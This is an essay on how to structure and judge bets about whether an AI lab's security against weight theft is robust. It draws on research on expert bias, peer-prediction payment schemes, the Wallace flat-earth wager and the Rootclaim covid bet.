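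1. Under contract A, the doubter would know it and refuse. A critic who had learned "A or B" would therefore take his acceptance to mean B, under which she would probably lose. She would refuse too.
2. Under contract E, the critic would know it and refuse. A doubter who had learned "D or E" would take her acceptance to mean D, under which he would probably lose. He would also refuse.
3. The critic, who has learned "C or D", now knows that the doubter will accept only if the contract is C. The doubter, who has learned "B or C", reaches the same conclusion about her.
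4. Under C, the verdict is a coin toss. Neither expects to gain, and anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will refuse.

A bettor who thinks only one step ahead will miss this. The critic might find that, by his own figures, the doubter would accept under both C and D, and conclude that she learns nothing from his acceptance. Milgrom and Stokey note that a colleague called their result the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would not join a club that would have him as a member.

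Habryka and Kasten did not meet all of these conditions. They disagreed about how much the missing technical barrier meant, and they had no earlier market in which to bet on their initial differences. Two careful people in their position could therefore both want to bet. The best explanation would be that they interpreted the evidence differently or had started from different assumptions, since private information alone would not be enough to make them both want to bet.

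The squared-error bet has the same problem. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* states its result for people with "immutable beliefs", who do not change their minds when they learn what others think. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) acknowledges that people who do change their minds may stay out of a bet where one side gains what the other loses, and mentions subsidies as an option. Someone who wanted to know what both sides really expected could pay each side $50 to take part.

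### What an offer reveals

People who offer odds in public should allow for who might accept. Suppose the critic thinks there is an even chance that whoever responds has seen the confidential contracts and knows what the expert will say. An informed person accepts only if the verdict will be "robust", while an uninformed one always accepts. If someone accepts, the chance of "not robust" is no longer 0.78 but

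(0.78 × 0.5) / (0.78 × 0.5 + 0.22) = 0.64.

That is below two thirds. The offer seemed to be worth $34, but she should expect to lose about $8 if anyone accepts it.

A cautious person offers shorter odds than her own probability would justify. In a comment on Econlib's *I’m sure that a Democrat will win in 2008*, a reader wrote that he offers odds close to the probability he would give after learning that someone wants to take the other side of the bet. Habryka's probability may have been well above two thirds when he offered 2:1, or he may have chosen a round number without much calculation.

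### What an acceptance reveals

The doubter can accept a 2:1 offer even if he thinks "not robust" is the more likely verdict. At a *q* of 0.6, he would still expect to gain $20. It would therefore be a mistake to report his acceptance as a vote of confidence in Anthropic's defences.

The doubter also has to consider why the critic is making the offer. In the comment with his offer to Kasten, Habryka said he had heard from one or two Anthropic employees. They were not fully up to date and did not want to commit themselves, but he said nobody he had talked to had reacted as if the company was likely to be robust. If an offer like this moved the doubter from 0.48 to 0.70, he should decline odds that had looked generous before. His refusal would be honest, even if he had changed his mind only about the verdict and not about the defences.

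### What a refusal reveals

In Econlib's *Bets Beat the Market Epistemically*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that it makes no sense for him to hold a firm view about future unemployment and refuse to bet on it. In another Econlib post, he compares a normal person who won't back his words with money to a weasel.

Many reasons to decline a bet are less evasive. The doubter expects to gain $56 from the 2:1 offer, but negotiating the wording and recruiting an expert could easily take him a day. A commenter at Econlib wrote that his wife would not like seeing him lose thousands of dollars on a political bet, and that he might not trust a stranger to pay up. Dourado adds in *Some points on betting* that people with a large following receive a stream of belligerent challenges, which must be exhausting. Accepting every reasonable bet would also leave them little time for anything else.

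An onlooker might learn little from a refusal. Suppose 20% of people who mean what they say about the defences would accept such a bet, and 5% of people who don't mean it would also accept. An onlooker who starts with a 50% probability that the doubter means it should raise that probability to 80% if he accepts. If he refuses, the onlooker should lower it only to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95), or 46%. Refusals would be better evidence in a group where nearly everyone who means what they say agrees to bet.

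Kasten answered the offer with questions and did not refuse it. Nobody can sensibly set odds on the expert's verdict without knowing what she will judge. Critics would have better grounds for suspicion if he had been offered a small bet on a precise question, with an agreed expert, and had declined without giving a reason.

### Do bets discourage loose talk?

In Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), the economist Alex Tabarrok argued that willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief, because a bet costs someone who is talking nonsense more than someone who believes what he says. He was defending a bet that the forecaster Nate Silver had offered the television host Joe Scarborough. Silver had given Barack Obama a 73.6% chance of winning the presidential election, and Scarborough, who considered the race even, called him a joke. Silver offered to bet $1,000, later $2,000,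 with the money going to the Red Cross, according to The Week's *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet*. The public editor of the New York Times, which carried Silver's blog, thought the offer inappropriate.

He also thought Silver should be willing to take either side at the odds his model implied, with a coin toss to decide which. This is a good test for the bettors here too, since a critic who claims that *q* is 0.78 should be as willing to buy the $1 contract at 78 cents as to sell it.

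In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* (2013), Tabarrok wrote that betting makes people more careful and precise, and quoted another writer's view that negotiating clear terms forces people to make specific claims. He also mentioned once betting Caplan on how an expert would answer a question, so Habryka's idea had at least one precedent.

The bettors could get most of that precision by writing the question together, without staking any money. The stakes add a penalty for exaggeration, but only about the verdict, so a critic can overstate her opinion of Anthropic at little cost if the expert condemns most systems. Suppose she thinks the defences have a 50% chance of failing but publicly claims to be certain they would fail. To match that claim in the squared-error bet, she has to report a *q* of 0.9. If the expert's false-alarm rate is 0.3, her honest report would be 0.6, and exaggerating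 costs her an expected $45. If the false-alarm rate is 0.7, her honest report would be 0.8, and exaggerating costs her an expected $5.

Tyler Cowen, who shares the blog with Tabarrok, doubted that small personal bets reveal much about beliefs. He thought people make them for the pride of taking part, much as they stay loyal to a sports team. In an exchange that Caplan quoted at Econlib, Cowen feared that a duty to bet would become "a tax upon ideas". Caplan partly conceded this, but called it a tax on thinking out loud and then refusing to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. Habryka's post was a long argument published for others to criticise, and discussion would suffer if people had to risk money on such arguments to publish them.

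A bet can also be insurance. The economist Noah Smith, quoted in *[LINK] Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, argued that a bet's risk depends on what else the bettor owns. Someone whose savings would suffer if experts declared Anthropic's defences weak might bet on "not robust" to offset some of the loss, without thinking that verdict likely. Tabarrok reported that Smith had made bets with two people so that he could not lose. But Tabarrok thought this was unusual because most personal bets, such as his own on an expert's answer, have no matching bet elsewhere.

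Because of these objections, an outsider can infer less from a bet between Habryka and Kasten, but can still learn something from it. The bettors could address most of the objections by publishing their probabilities and reasons and disclosing any other interest in the verdict.

### Predicting the verdicts of research panels

Everything so far assumes that people can predict what experts will say. Munafo, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations*. They used Britain's 2014 Research Excellence Framework, in which expert panels graded the research of university departments. Each department's grades can be averaged into a score between 0 and 4.

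The researchers invited chemists at British universities, including doctoral students, to bet on the scores of 33 chemistry departments before the results came out. Sixteen took part. Each first filled in a survey with a prediction for every department, then received 10,000 points, worth £30, to trade for two weeks. For each department, traders could buy contracts on eight ranges of scores, and a contract paid 100 points if the score fell in its range. A computer program always offered to buy and sell contracts, and raised a contract's price as people bought it.

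The market's predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with the panels' scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. A simple average of the survey answers did better, at 0.80, and an average that gave more weight to people who knew a department well reached 0.82. The market was slightly better at ranking the departments, with a correlation of 0.83 compared with 0.80 for both survey averages. It predicted Cambridge's score of 3.54 exactly, but predicted 2.85 for Liverpool, which the panels gave 3.50, the second-highest score.

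In absolute terms, the market's predictions were closer to the true scores than the survey's, but this was partly luck. The program started every department at 2.75, which happened to be near the scores of the weaker ones. Little trading took place to move the prices, as half the departments had four traders or fewer and two had none. The scores from the previous exercise in 2008 also predicted the new ones about as well as the market did, with a correlation of 0.84 for the scores and 0.79 for the order.

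Munafo and colleagues therefore provide some evidence that informed people can predict a panel's verdict, but little that they need to bet to do so. They measured success by agreement with the panels, so they tested *q* but could not check *p*, whether the panels had judged the research correctly. Their traders could also learn from a previous exercise, whereas no panel has yet judged a lab's defences against its own compute providers.

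Prediction markets can also fail. In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, 39 researchers bet on 22 hypotheses in a social science programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. Neither the market nor a survey predicted the results well. The researchers were predicting the outcomes of new experiments, which may be harder than predicting experts' opinions.

Before staking anything, Habryka and Kasten could use the cheaper of the two methods, which is to ask 15 or 20 security specialists who are not on the panel for the probability that the panel will say "not robust", and average the answers. If the average were 75%, a doubter who had put the probability at 48% would have a good reason to reconsider before accepting 2:1 odds, and so would a critic who had planned to offer 9:1.

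## Check the incentives of bettors, experts and lab staff

Bettors who use an expert's hit and false-alarm rates to predict her verdict assume that she will say what she thinks. She may have reasons not to, and the bettors and the lab's staff may have reasons to influence her.

### Bettors with too little or too much at stake

In the squared-error bet with a $500 maximum, a critic whose probability is off by five percentage points gives up an expected $1.25 (500 × 0.05²), and one who is off by 20 points gives up $20. Neither amount would compensate her for an afternoon spent reading about data-centre security, so the money alone won't make her careful.

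Larger stakes would help, but they would also make it more profitable to influence the panel. The critic wins $111 or loses $189, so raising the chance of a "not robust" verdict by ten percentage points is worth $30 to her. If the bettors multiplied the stakes by 100, correcting a five-point error would be worth $125, and raising the chance of that verdict by ten points would be worth $3,000.

Pride can make a bettor careful even when the stakes are tiny, but it also gives her a reason to lobby the expert. Someone can also gain a reputation for confidence by offering bets that he expects nobody to take. Such bluffing is harder if the offer includes a sum, a draft question and a deadline, because a reader could accept it the same day.

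Some lobbying is useful, since the experts should see the best argument for each side. But a bettor who contacts an expert privately can hint at offering her future work or threaten to criticise her online. Bettors should therefore send everything through an organiser, who puts it in the shared file, and any bettor who contacts an expert privately should forfeit his stake.

Bettors can also influence the verdict by vetoing judges, and giving both sides the same number of vetoes is not always fair. Suppose nine of the 12 experts in a pool would say "not robust", and each side may strike three names. If both sides know everyone's views, the doubter removes three of the nine and the critic removes the three who disagree, leaving six who would all say "not robust". This is another reason to let each side nominate half the pool and to leave out anyone with a public position, since the bettors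 then have to guess whom to strike.

### Forensic experts and the side that hires them

Lawyers look for experts likely to support their case, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* points out, so prosecution and defence experts who disagree in court may have disagreed before anyone hired them. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) used deception to test whether being hired changes an expert's judgement.

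Researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two standard tools for assessing sex offenders, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) and the Static-99. In return, the experts would later score case files for $100 each. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 experts signed up and 108 returned three weeks later for the paid work. A lawyer briefed them for 15 minutes, telling half that he was working for the prosecution and the other half that he was working for the defence. They all then scored the same offenders, and only four guessed that the case was not real.

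In all three main cases, the experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The researchers also compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as if the two had met in court. In 29% of these pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher. Ordinary variation should produce that result in fewer than 3% of pairs. The largest difference between the two groups on either tool was 0.85 standard deviations.

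Experience and specialty made no difference. When the researchers asked afterwards who was most vulnerable to this bias, participants tended to name people unlike themselves, so an expert's assurance that she is impartial is weak evidence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that not every expert showed the bias. Palo Alto University adds that the effect was weaker on the Static-99, which leaves less to subjective judgement. This is another reason to give the panel a question with numerical limits instead of asking whether the defences are "robust".

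Both groups earned the same fee, so equal pay does not prevent this kind of loyalty. All participants believed they were working for a particular employer and were also briefed by a lawyer, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. The bettors should therefore make sure that neither side hires or briefs an expert alone.

A jointly appointed panel should be less biased than experts who work for opposing sides in court. But an expert who knows who nominated her could still favour that side. Suppose experts' probabilities that Anthropic's defences are robust have a standard deviation of 15 points. With an effect of 0.85 standard deviations, the two sides' nominees would differ by about 13 points. Someone who would otherwise say 45% might say 39% as the critic's nominee and 51% as the doubter's. Under the model wording, 39% means "not robust" and 51% means "cannot be determined".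 The organiser should therefore not tell panel members who nominated them.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Murrie's team showed that a hired expert's opinion can shift in the client's favour, but did not test a remedy. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested one in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to submit a yearly environmental audit by an auditor they chose and paid. The regulator could disqualify auditors for false reports, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, but the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable.

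The researchers took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000, often less than it cost to take the measurements.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this might happen but not when.
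- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had readings repeated at plants under the old rules. There, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to do this. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come just from using more honest firms. The plants with assigned auditors also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

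Duflo and colleagues introduced the rules as a package, so the experiment does not show how much each one contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself, and argued that the rules depend on each other. For instance, higher pay without checks would leave an auditor free to take side payments.

Bettors will find the repeated measurements hardest to copy. The colleges could sample the same chimney again, but nobody can check an expert's verdict by sending a team to steal the weights. A second specialist could check whether the expert's reasons match the file and follow the definitions in the question, but not whether her verdict is true. The Gujarat auditors also depended on repeat business from the same clients, whereas an expert judges a bet once.

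Ordinary security certification is closer to Gujarat's old rules, because the company hires its own auditor. The panel should ask who chose and paid the auditors whose reports it reads, though this arrangement isn't evidence that Anthropic's auditors are lenient. In Gujarat, audit prices below the cost of the work were a warning sign, so the panel could also ask how many days the auditors spent on site.

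### Pay the security expert

Together, the two experiments suggest these rules for paying the panel:

1. Both bettors deposit the fees with the organiser before anyone chooses the panel.
2. The organiser pays the same fee for every answer, including "cannot be determined", once the expert has handed in her reasons.
3. The fee covers the hours that the file requires.
4. Each expert discloses past work for Anthropic, its compute providers and the bettors, and accepts no work from them for a year afterwards.
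5. Each expert has a one-in-five chance that an independent specialist will check her reasons against the file.
6. Any bonus depends on how well she does on the seed questions.

The fourth rule matters because future work can be worth more than the fee. If an expert thinks that a verdict of "not robust" would reduce her chance of a $40,000 contract with Amazon by five percentage points, that verdict costs her an expected $2,000. A consultant who sells stronger defences has the opposite incentive, because an alarming verdict helps sell them. But a one-year ban would deter many cloud specialists, so the bettors may have to accept disclosure instead.

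Paying experts properly is also expensive. Three experts working for two days each at $1,500 a day would cost $9,000, or 30 times the $300 pot. The bettors could shorten the file, find a donor with no interest in the verdict or ask for volunteers, though some volunteers will offer their time because they want a particular result.

An expert may also follow the opinion of her field. If most of her colleagues distrust cloud data centres, she may worry that she will look naive if she says Anthropic has done better than usual. The organiser can reduce this pressure by publishing the panel's names and answers separately, so that readers cannot tell who gave which answer.

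### Reward accuracy when nobody sees the truth

A flat fee removes an expert's reason to favour one side, but it gives her no reason to work hard. A proper scoring rule would give her one, but it needs a true answer to compare hers with. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 schemes that instead compare people's answers with each other.

The simplest scheme pays two people when their answers match. Lehmann gives the example of someone who recognises a photograph of an Iberian lynx. If she expects her partner to write "lynx", she will do better to write "lynx" too than to give the more precise answer. An expert who knows something unusual about Anthropic's contract would have the same reason to ignore it when answering.

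Peer prediction instead pays an expert according to how well her answer predicts another expert's. Suppose the defences are equally likely to hold or fail, and each expert concludes "not robust" 90% of the time if they fail and 30% of the time if they hold. The chance that a second expert will say "not robust" is then 75% if the first has concluded "not robust" and 37.5% if she has concluded "robust". The organiser converts the first expert's answer into the matching forecast of the second's, and pays her more the smaller the forecast's squared error. An expert who has concluded "not robust" and trusts her colleague to be honest expects a squared error of 0.19 if she says so and 0.33 if she lies.

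However, two experts who always say "not robust", whatever they find, have an error of only 0.06 each, compared with an average of 0.21 if both are honest. In an experiment Lehmann describes, online workers playing a simple version of peer prediction soon coordinated on false answers that paid better, and were less truthful than people on a flat fee. Coordinating was easy because they played many rounds and could see what each combination of answers would earn. Telling the truth also took no effort, which favoured the flat fee. A panel that meets once would find it harder to coordinate, but the experts could still all give the answer they assume their field believes. The token holders who voted on Zelensky's suit had a similar reason to follow one another.

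Reciprocal scoring makes coordination harder by randomly dividing people into two groups and paying each group according to how close its median forecast is to the other's. Its inventors tested a variant on 1,284 people in ten forecasting tasks. Some received a flat fee, some earned more for accuracy, and the rest earned more for predicting the forecasts of a separate team with an excellent record. According to Lehmann, those predicting the team's forecasts were significantly more accurate than those on a flat fee, and about as accurate as those rewarded for accuracy.

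The participants probably expected the skilled team to be close to the truth, so they had good reason to look for the truth. They might have behaved differently if they had been predicting people like themselves. For a bet on Anthropic's defences, two panels could predict each other's median, but both would need to see the same file. If only one panel had seen an unusually strong contract, its members would lose money by taking it into account, because the other panel's median wouldn't reflect it.

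### Pay against a better-informed forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that compares each forecast with that of a later participant who knows more:

1. Experts arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and adds her own.
2. After each forecast, the organiser ends the market with a fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
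3. The last few experts receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone else earns or loses money according to whether she moved the forecast towards or away from the final one.

If the previous forecast was *q*₀, hers is *q* and the final one is *r*, an expert receives

$100 × [*r* ln(*q* / *q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*₀))],

where ln is the natural logarithm and $100 is an arbitrary scale. Suppose the forecast that the defences would fail stands at 50%. An expert with the same hit and false-alarm rates as before concludes "not robust", so she honestly raises the forecast to 75%. If the next expert independently agrees, he raises it to 90%, and if he disagrees, he lowers it to 30%. Should the market end there, she gains $30 in the first case and loses $36 in the second. She thinks the first has a 75% chance, so she expects to gain $13.

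Now suppose she lies and forecasts 12.5%, the forecast she would give if she had concluded "robust". The next expert believes her and forecasts either 30% or 2%. She still expects to gain $11, because she has misled the person whose forecast determines her pay. But if two experts follow her, their evidence corrects more of the lie, and she expects to lose $16. So the last few participants receive a flat fee, and everyone else's pay depends on a forecast made several steps after their own.

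Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, which means that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. In other equilibria, everyone repeats the same number, but nobody earns anything because nobody improves on the previous forecast. The proof assumes that participants share the same prior beliefs and that their evidence is independent given the truth. Security experts who have all read the same public documents do not meet the second condition. If they all wrongly assume that Anthropic has ordinary contracts, the final forecast will contain the same mistake, and the market will reward people for moving towards that forecast.

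The design also needs more participants than most bettors could recruit, and Srinivasan and colleagues say researchers still need to test it in practice. Other markets have paid traders without using the outcome of an event. *Second-Generation Prediction Markets for Information Aggregation* (Slamka, Jank and Skiera, 2012) compares several ways of setting the payoffs.

Forecasts alone can also leave out what the experts know. In an example from Osipov and Osipov's *Collective Intelligence in Science* (2026), three possibilities are equally likely. One expert has ruled out the second and another has ruled out the third, so each gives the first a probability of one half. The average is also one half, although their combined knowledge proves the first. *Collective Intelligence in Science* proposes a play-money market with a chat, where traders profit by moving the price when they explain what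 they know. A random draw then settles the market, and the final price sets the probability of a "yes" result. The earlier version, in *From Prediction Markets to Interpretable Collective Intelligence* (2022), assumes that no single trader can distort the final price, which would not hold for a panel of three. An open chat would also reward people for posting details of a lab's weaknesses.

Another option is to pay by a proper scoring rule if the truth ever comes out. Lehmann notes that even a small chance of checking an answer preserves the incentive to be honest. If a full audit has a 10% chance of settling the defence question within five years, a $2,000 bonus paid only if it does is worth the same on average as a guaranteed $200.

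This works only if the chance of an audit does not depend on whether the defences are robust. Suppose the chance that someone publishes an audit is 15% if they are robust and 5% if they are not. An expert who thinks both equally likely knows that her answer will count only if an audit appears, in which case there is a 75% chance that the defences are robust. She maximises her bonus by reporting 75%, which changes her answer from "cannot be determined" to "robust".

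Lehmann finds the evidence for these schemes sparse and weak overall, and does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business, partly because people often do not understand how their answers affect their pay. Bettors with a small panel should therefore pay a flat fee, plus a bonus for the seed questions if they can afford one.

### Bets by insiders

Employees of Anthropic and its compute providers know more about the defences than an outside expert, but they may not be free to disclose what they know. Betting could let them profit from a secret without revealing it. An engineer who knows that the panel will see an unusually strong contract could accept every 2:1 offer on "not robust" that he finds.

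Letting insiders bet in an open market would move the price towards what they know, but an insider may also be able to change the verdict. If the engineer has bet on "not robust", he profits when the contract never reaches the panel. If he maintains one of the defences, he could profit by leaving a fault in place. A sudden change in the price could also alert thieves to a weakness.

The terms should therefore bar current and recent staff of Anthropic, its providers and their auditors from betting, along with the panel, the organiser and their households. Two people who know each other can enforce this fairly easily. Anonymous accounts make it unenforceable in a public market, which is a good reason not to run one on a lab's security.

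A bettor who has heard secrets from an employee has some of the employee's advantage. Habryka disclosed such conversations when he offered his bet, and the terms should require bettors to do so. A bettor who cannot describe what he knows without exposing a source or a security flaw should not bet. An employee who believes the defences are weak can still report the concern through a lawful channel, and others will find the warning more credible if the employee has no money on the verdict.

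### When a stake rewards a leak or a break-in

Someone who has bet on "not robust" profits if the panel decides that the defences are weak, and a successful theft would be strong evidence that they are. Few people would risk prison for $111, but in a large market, someone who spent $100,000 on contracts at 20 cents each would receive $500,000 if they paid out. A market on whether anyone will steal Claude's weights by a given date would be worse, because a thief could buy contracts and then cause the payout.

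A bet on a lab's security would give researchers another reason to publish a flaw, which is easier than stealing weights. Researchers already have trouble reporting flaws safely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that many AI companies have no official channel for reporting jailbreaks. Where a reporting programme exists, it often requires a broad confidentiality agreement, and the company judges the severity of its own flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that frustrated researchers may publish their findings for attention or to force a quick repair, and that malicious ones may sell them.

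They accept that some secrecy is necessary, because criminals could use a jailbreak before the company fixes it. They propose a time limit on secrecy, after which researchers could describe their work in general terms, and an independent body to receive reports and coordinate repairs. They also praise Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks, which accepts reports from anyone without a confidentiality agreement and allows publication at an agreed time. Jailbreaks are different from weaknesses in a data centre, which may take much longer to repair, but bettors can borrow the approach. The terms of a bet could say:

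> The panel uses only the evidence in the file on its closing date. The organiser rejects anything obtained through unauthorised access or in breach of confidence. Anyone who discovers a flaw reports it immediately to Anthropic and the affected provider, and does not publish details that would help an attacker. If anyone steals the weights or publishes a usable method for stealing them before the panel reports, the bet ends and both stakes go to a charity agreed in advance. The panel publishes its probabilities and a general summary. Reasons that reveal a weakness go only to Anthropic and the affected provider.

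Returning the stakes after a breach would be a mistake, because a critic who expected to lose $189 could keep it by causing a leak. If both stakes go to charity, neither bettor can gain from a breach. The rule against leaked evidence may favour the company by excluding a genuine whistleblower's documents. The bettors could reduce this advantage by admitting documents that a regulator or a court has made public.

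An expert who receives confidential documents will probably have to sign an agreement with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the company's reward programme for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and other such weapons forbids participants to disclose flaws, even fixed ones, without its consent. Under similar terms, Anthropic could block an unwelcome verdict. The agreement should guarantee that the expert may publish her probability, and give the company a fixed period to ask her to remove dangerous details from the summary.

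Keeping the reasons confidential also makes it harder for readers to tell whether the panel answered the question as worded. The organiser could ask an independent specialist to read the full reasons under the same agreement and state publicly whether the summary is fair. Thieves would still learn something from a verdict of "not robust" without the reasons, but a provider's executive who could assemble the team in the model question would probably know the weak points already.

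## Settle the bet and judge what the verdict shows

The loser of a judged bet can always blame the judge, so the terms must ensure that the winner gets paid even if the loser rejects the verdict. They can't make the loser agree with it, and often the loser shouldn't, because a single verdict may be weak evidence. Two earlier wagers, on the shape of the earth and the origin of covid, ran into these problems.

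### The flat-earth wager

In January 1870 John Hampden, who believed that the earth is flat, advertised in the journal *Scientific Opinion* that he would bet up to £500 that no one could show an intelligent referee a curved railway, canal or lake. The Law Gazette puts £500 then at about £75,000 today. Alfred Russel Wallace, the naturalist who had worked out natural selection independently of Darwin, accepted. Wallace recalled in *Wallace Life extract 365ff* that he first consulted the geologist Charles Lyell, who thought a plain demonstration might stop "these foolish people".

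The Queen's Bench Division's *Hampden v. Walsh* (1876) sets out the terms. Wallace would receive both stakes if, by 15 March, he proved by measurement that the surface of some canal, river or lake was curved. He had to satisfy two referees, who could appoint an umpire if they disagreed. The bet would be void if either man died, and bad weather would extend the deadline by a month.

Hampden's referee was William Carpenter, a printer who had written a book arguing that the earth is flat. Wallace's was a surgeon and amateur astronomer named Coulcher. John Henry Walsh, who edited a sporting paper called the *Field*, held the money.

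The test took place on a straight six-mile stretch of the Old Bedford canal. Wallace set up a telescope on one bridge, a black band on another, and a disc on a pole halfway between them, all at the same height above the water. If the water was flat, the disc would cover the band. If it curved as expected, the disc would appear about five feet higher than the band. Hampden, Carpenter and Walsh had all seen a diagram of the two cases and agreed it was right.

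Through the telescope, the disc appeared above the band. Carpenter signed a sketch of the view as correct, but said it proved nothing because the telescope was not level. Wallace then set up a borrowed surveyor's level. Carpenter looked through it, said the three points lay in a perfect straight line, and jumped for joy. Hampden declined to look through either instrument and said he trusted Carpenter.

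The referees had agreed on what they saw but disagreed about what it meant. More careful wording would have helped little, since Hampden's side had already approved the diagram. The bettors mistakenly accepted a referee who had published a book arguing for one side. Carpenter then withdrew, so the referees never appointed an umpire. After some correspondence, the bettors left the decision to Walsh, who read both reports and found that Wallace had proved a curve of about five feet.

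Walsh published the reports and sketches, and let Carpenter submit a long argument against the decision. He then told Hampden that he would pay Wallace on a set date unless Hampden gave him a reason not to. Hampden replied by demanding his £500 back. Walsh paid Wallace the full £1,000 anyway, after Wallace promised to cover any legal claim against Walsh.

Hampden harassed Wallace for more than fifteen years. He wrote to the officers of Wallace's scientific societies, calling him a cheat and a swindler, and sent Wallace's wife a letter threatening his life. In 1871 a jury awarded Wallace £600 for libel, but Hampden had transferred his property to his son-in-law and Wallace collected nothing. Hampden twice apologised in the newspapers to avoid prison, but started again each time. He served two months in prison, and in March 1875 a judge sentenced him to another twelve months, of which he served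 about six.

The Chelmsford Chronicle's *The Libel Case* transcribes the 1875 trial. Hampden objected that Walsh knew no science, and the judge reminded him that he himself had accepted Walsh. Hampden also claimed that the bet had only ever been about a curve on a few miles of water, not the shape of the earth, and that Wallace could have ended the dispute by paying £5 to repeat the test. The judge answered that Wallace had already won the decision.

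### Why the loser got his stake back

The judge, Lord Chief Justice Cockburn, told Hampden in court that he could not revoke Walsh's authority after Walsh had decided against him. Ten months later, in *Hampden v Walsh*, Cockburn and two colleagues held that Hampden could revoke it even after the decision.

Walsh's lawyers had argued that the agreement was a scientific experiment, not a wager. The judges disagreed because each man had staked money on the result, the winner took everything, and none of the money paid for the experiment. The two men had also called it a wager in writing.

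An 1845 act had made all wagers void, so a winner could not sue for his winnings. But earlier courts had decided that a bettor could still recover his own stake if he asked for it before the stakeholder paid it out, and the Queen's Bench Division followed them. In the judges' view, a stakeholder is mainly the agent of the person who deposits the money and may deal with it only while that person allows it. Hampden had asked for his stake before Walsh paid it out, so Walsh owed him £500.

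Wallace had to bear the loss because of his promise to Walsh. Hampden owed him £687 from the libel case but had made himself bankrupt. They settled, and Wallace paid £277. Wallace reckoned that the lawsuits and prosecutions cost him considerably more than the £500 he had won, and he came to regard accepting the bet as an ethical lapse.

The judges were applying a Victorian statute, so bettors can't rely on their decision to know the law today in England or in an American state. Before depositing any money, Habryka and Kasten would need to check the current law where each of them and the stakeholder lives. They should also design the bet so that it works even if no court will enforce it.

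A prize may be treated differently from a wager. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* recalls that a Holocaust-denial group offered $50,000 for proof that the Holocaust had happened, then rejected an Auschwitz survivor's evidence. The survivor sued and won. He had staked nothing, so the offer lacked the mutual stakes that Cockburn and his colleagues considered essential to a wager.

### Steps of settlement

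Hampden could reclaim his stake because Walsh announced the decision, heard objections and only then paid. Bettors can avoid this by hearing complaints while the verdict is still sealed:

1. Before the panel starts work, each bettor deposits the most he or she could lose, which is $500 in the squared-error bet. The stakeholder has no vote. Walsh was both stakeholder and umpire, which made it easier for Hampden to accuse him of theft.
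2. By a fixed date, the experts give the organiser their final probabilities and written reasons, signed, dated and sealed. If too few of them answer in time, the bet is void.
3. The bettors then have a week to report any breach of the terms, such as private contact with an expert. If a specialist is to check that the reasons follow the file and the definitions, she does it now. Neither bettor knows who has won, so neither can use a complaint to escape a loss.
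4. Someone whom the bettors named in advance rules on the complaints. If a breach could have affected an expert's answer, the next person on the list replaces her.
5. The organiser opens the answers and applies the agreed rule for split panels. If the bet is void, both stakes go back.
6. The stakeholder pays the same day. If the critic and the doubter had written 0.78 and 0.48, a verdict of "not robust" would give $611 to the critic and $389 to the doubter.
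7. The organiser publishes the result and whatever reasons are safe to release.

The loser cannot appeal by claiming that the experts overlooked an argument or reached the wrong answer. If a breach of the bet's terms, such as a secret payment to an expert, comes to light only after the loser has paid, the winner should return the money. The loser may be unable to force repayment, so it depends on the winner's honesty and reputation.

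### The covid debate

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, a project that tries to answer disputed questions by giving each piece of evidence a probability and combining the probabilities. He offered to bet $100,000 on any of its conclusions, including that covid had escaped from a laboratory. Peter Miller, a physics student and programmer, accepted the bet on covid. He had never taken part in a debate, and $100,000 was a large part of his wealth. Scott Alexander held the stakes for a fee of $1,000 and described what followed on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

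Wilf and Miller advertised for judges on the blog's Reddit forum. They agreed on Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with experience in mathematical virology. The bettors paid each judge $5,000 for about 100 hours of work.

Miller thought a fair judge would have an 80% chance of favouring a natural origin. The chance that both judges would rule against him was therefore 4% if their errors were independent, or 20% if they always agreed.

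By contrast, Wilf and the anti-vaccine campaigner Steve Kirsch had spent a year trying to agree on judges for a similar bet. Alexander thinks good judges are available only when many intelligent people are still undecided. He argues that anyone without a firm opinion on whether the earth is flat would be too strange to trust as a judge. If Habryka is right that most security experts already agree with him, a doubter may find it hard to accept a panel of them as judges.

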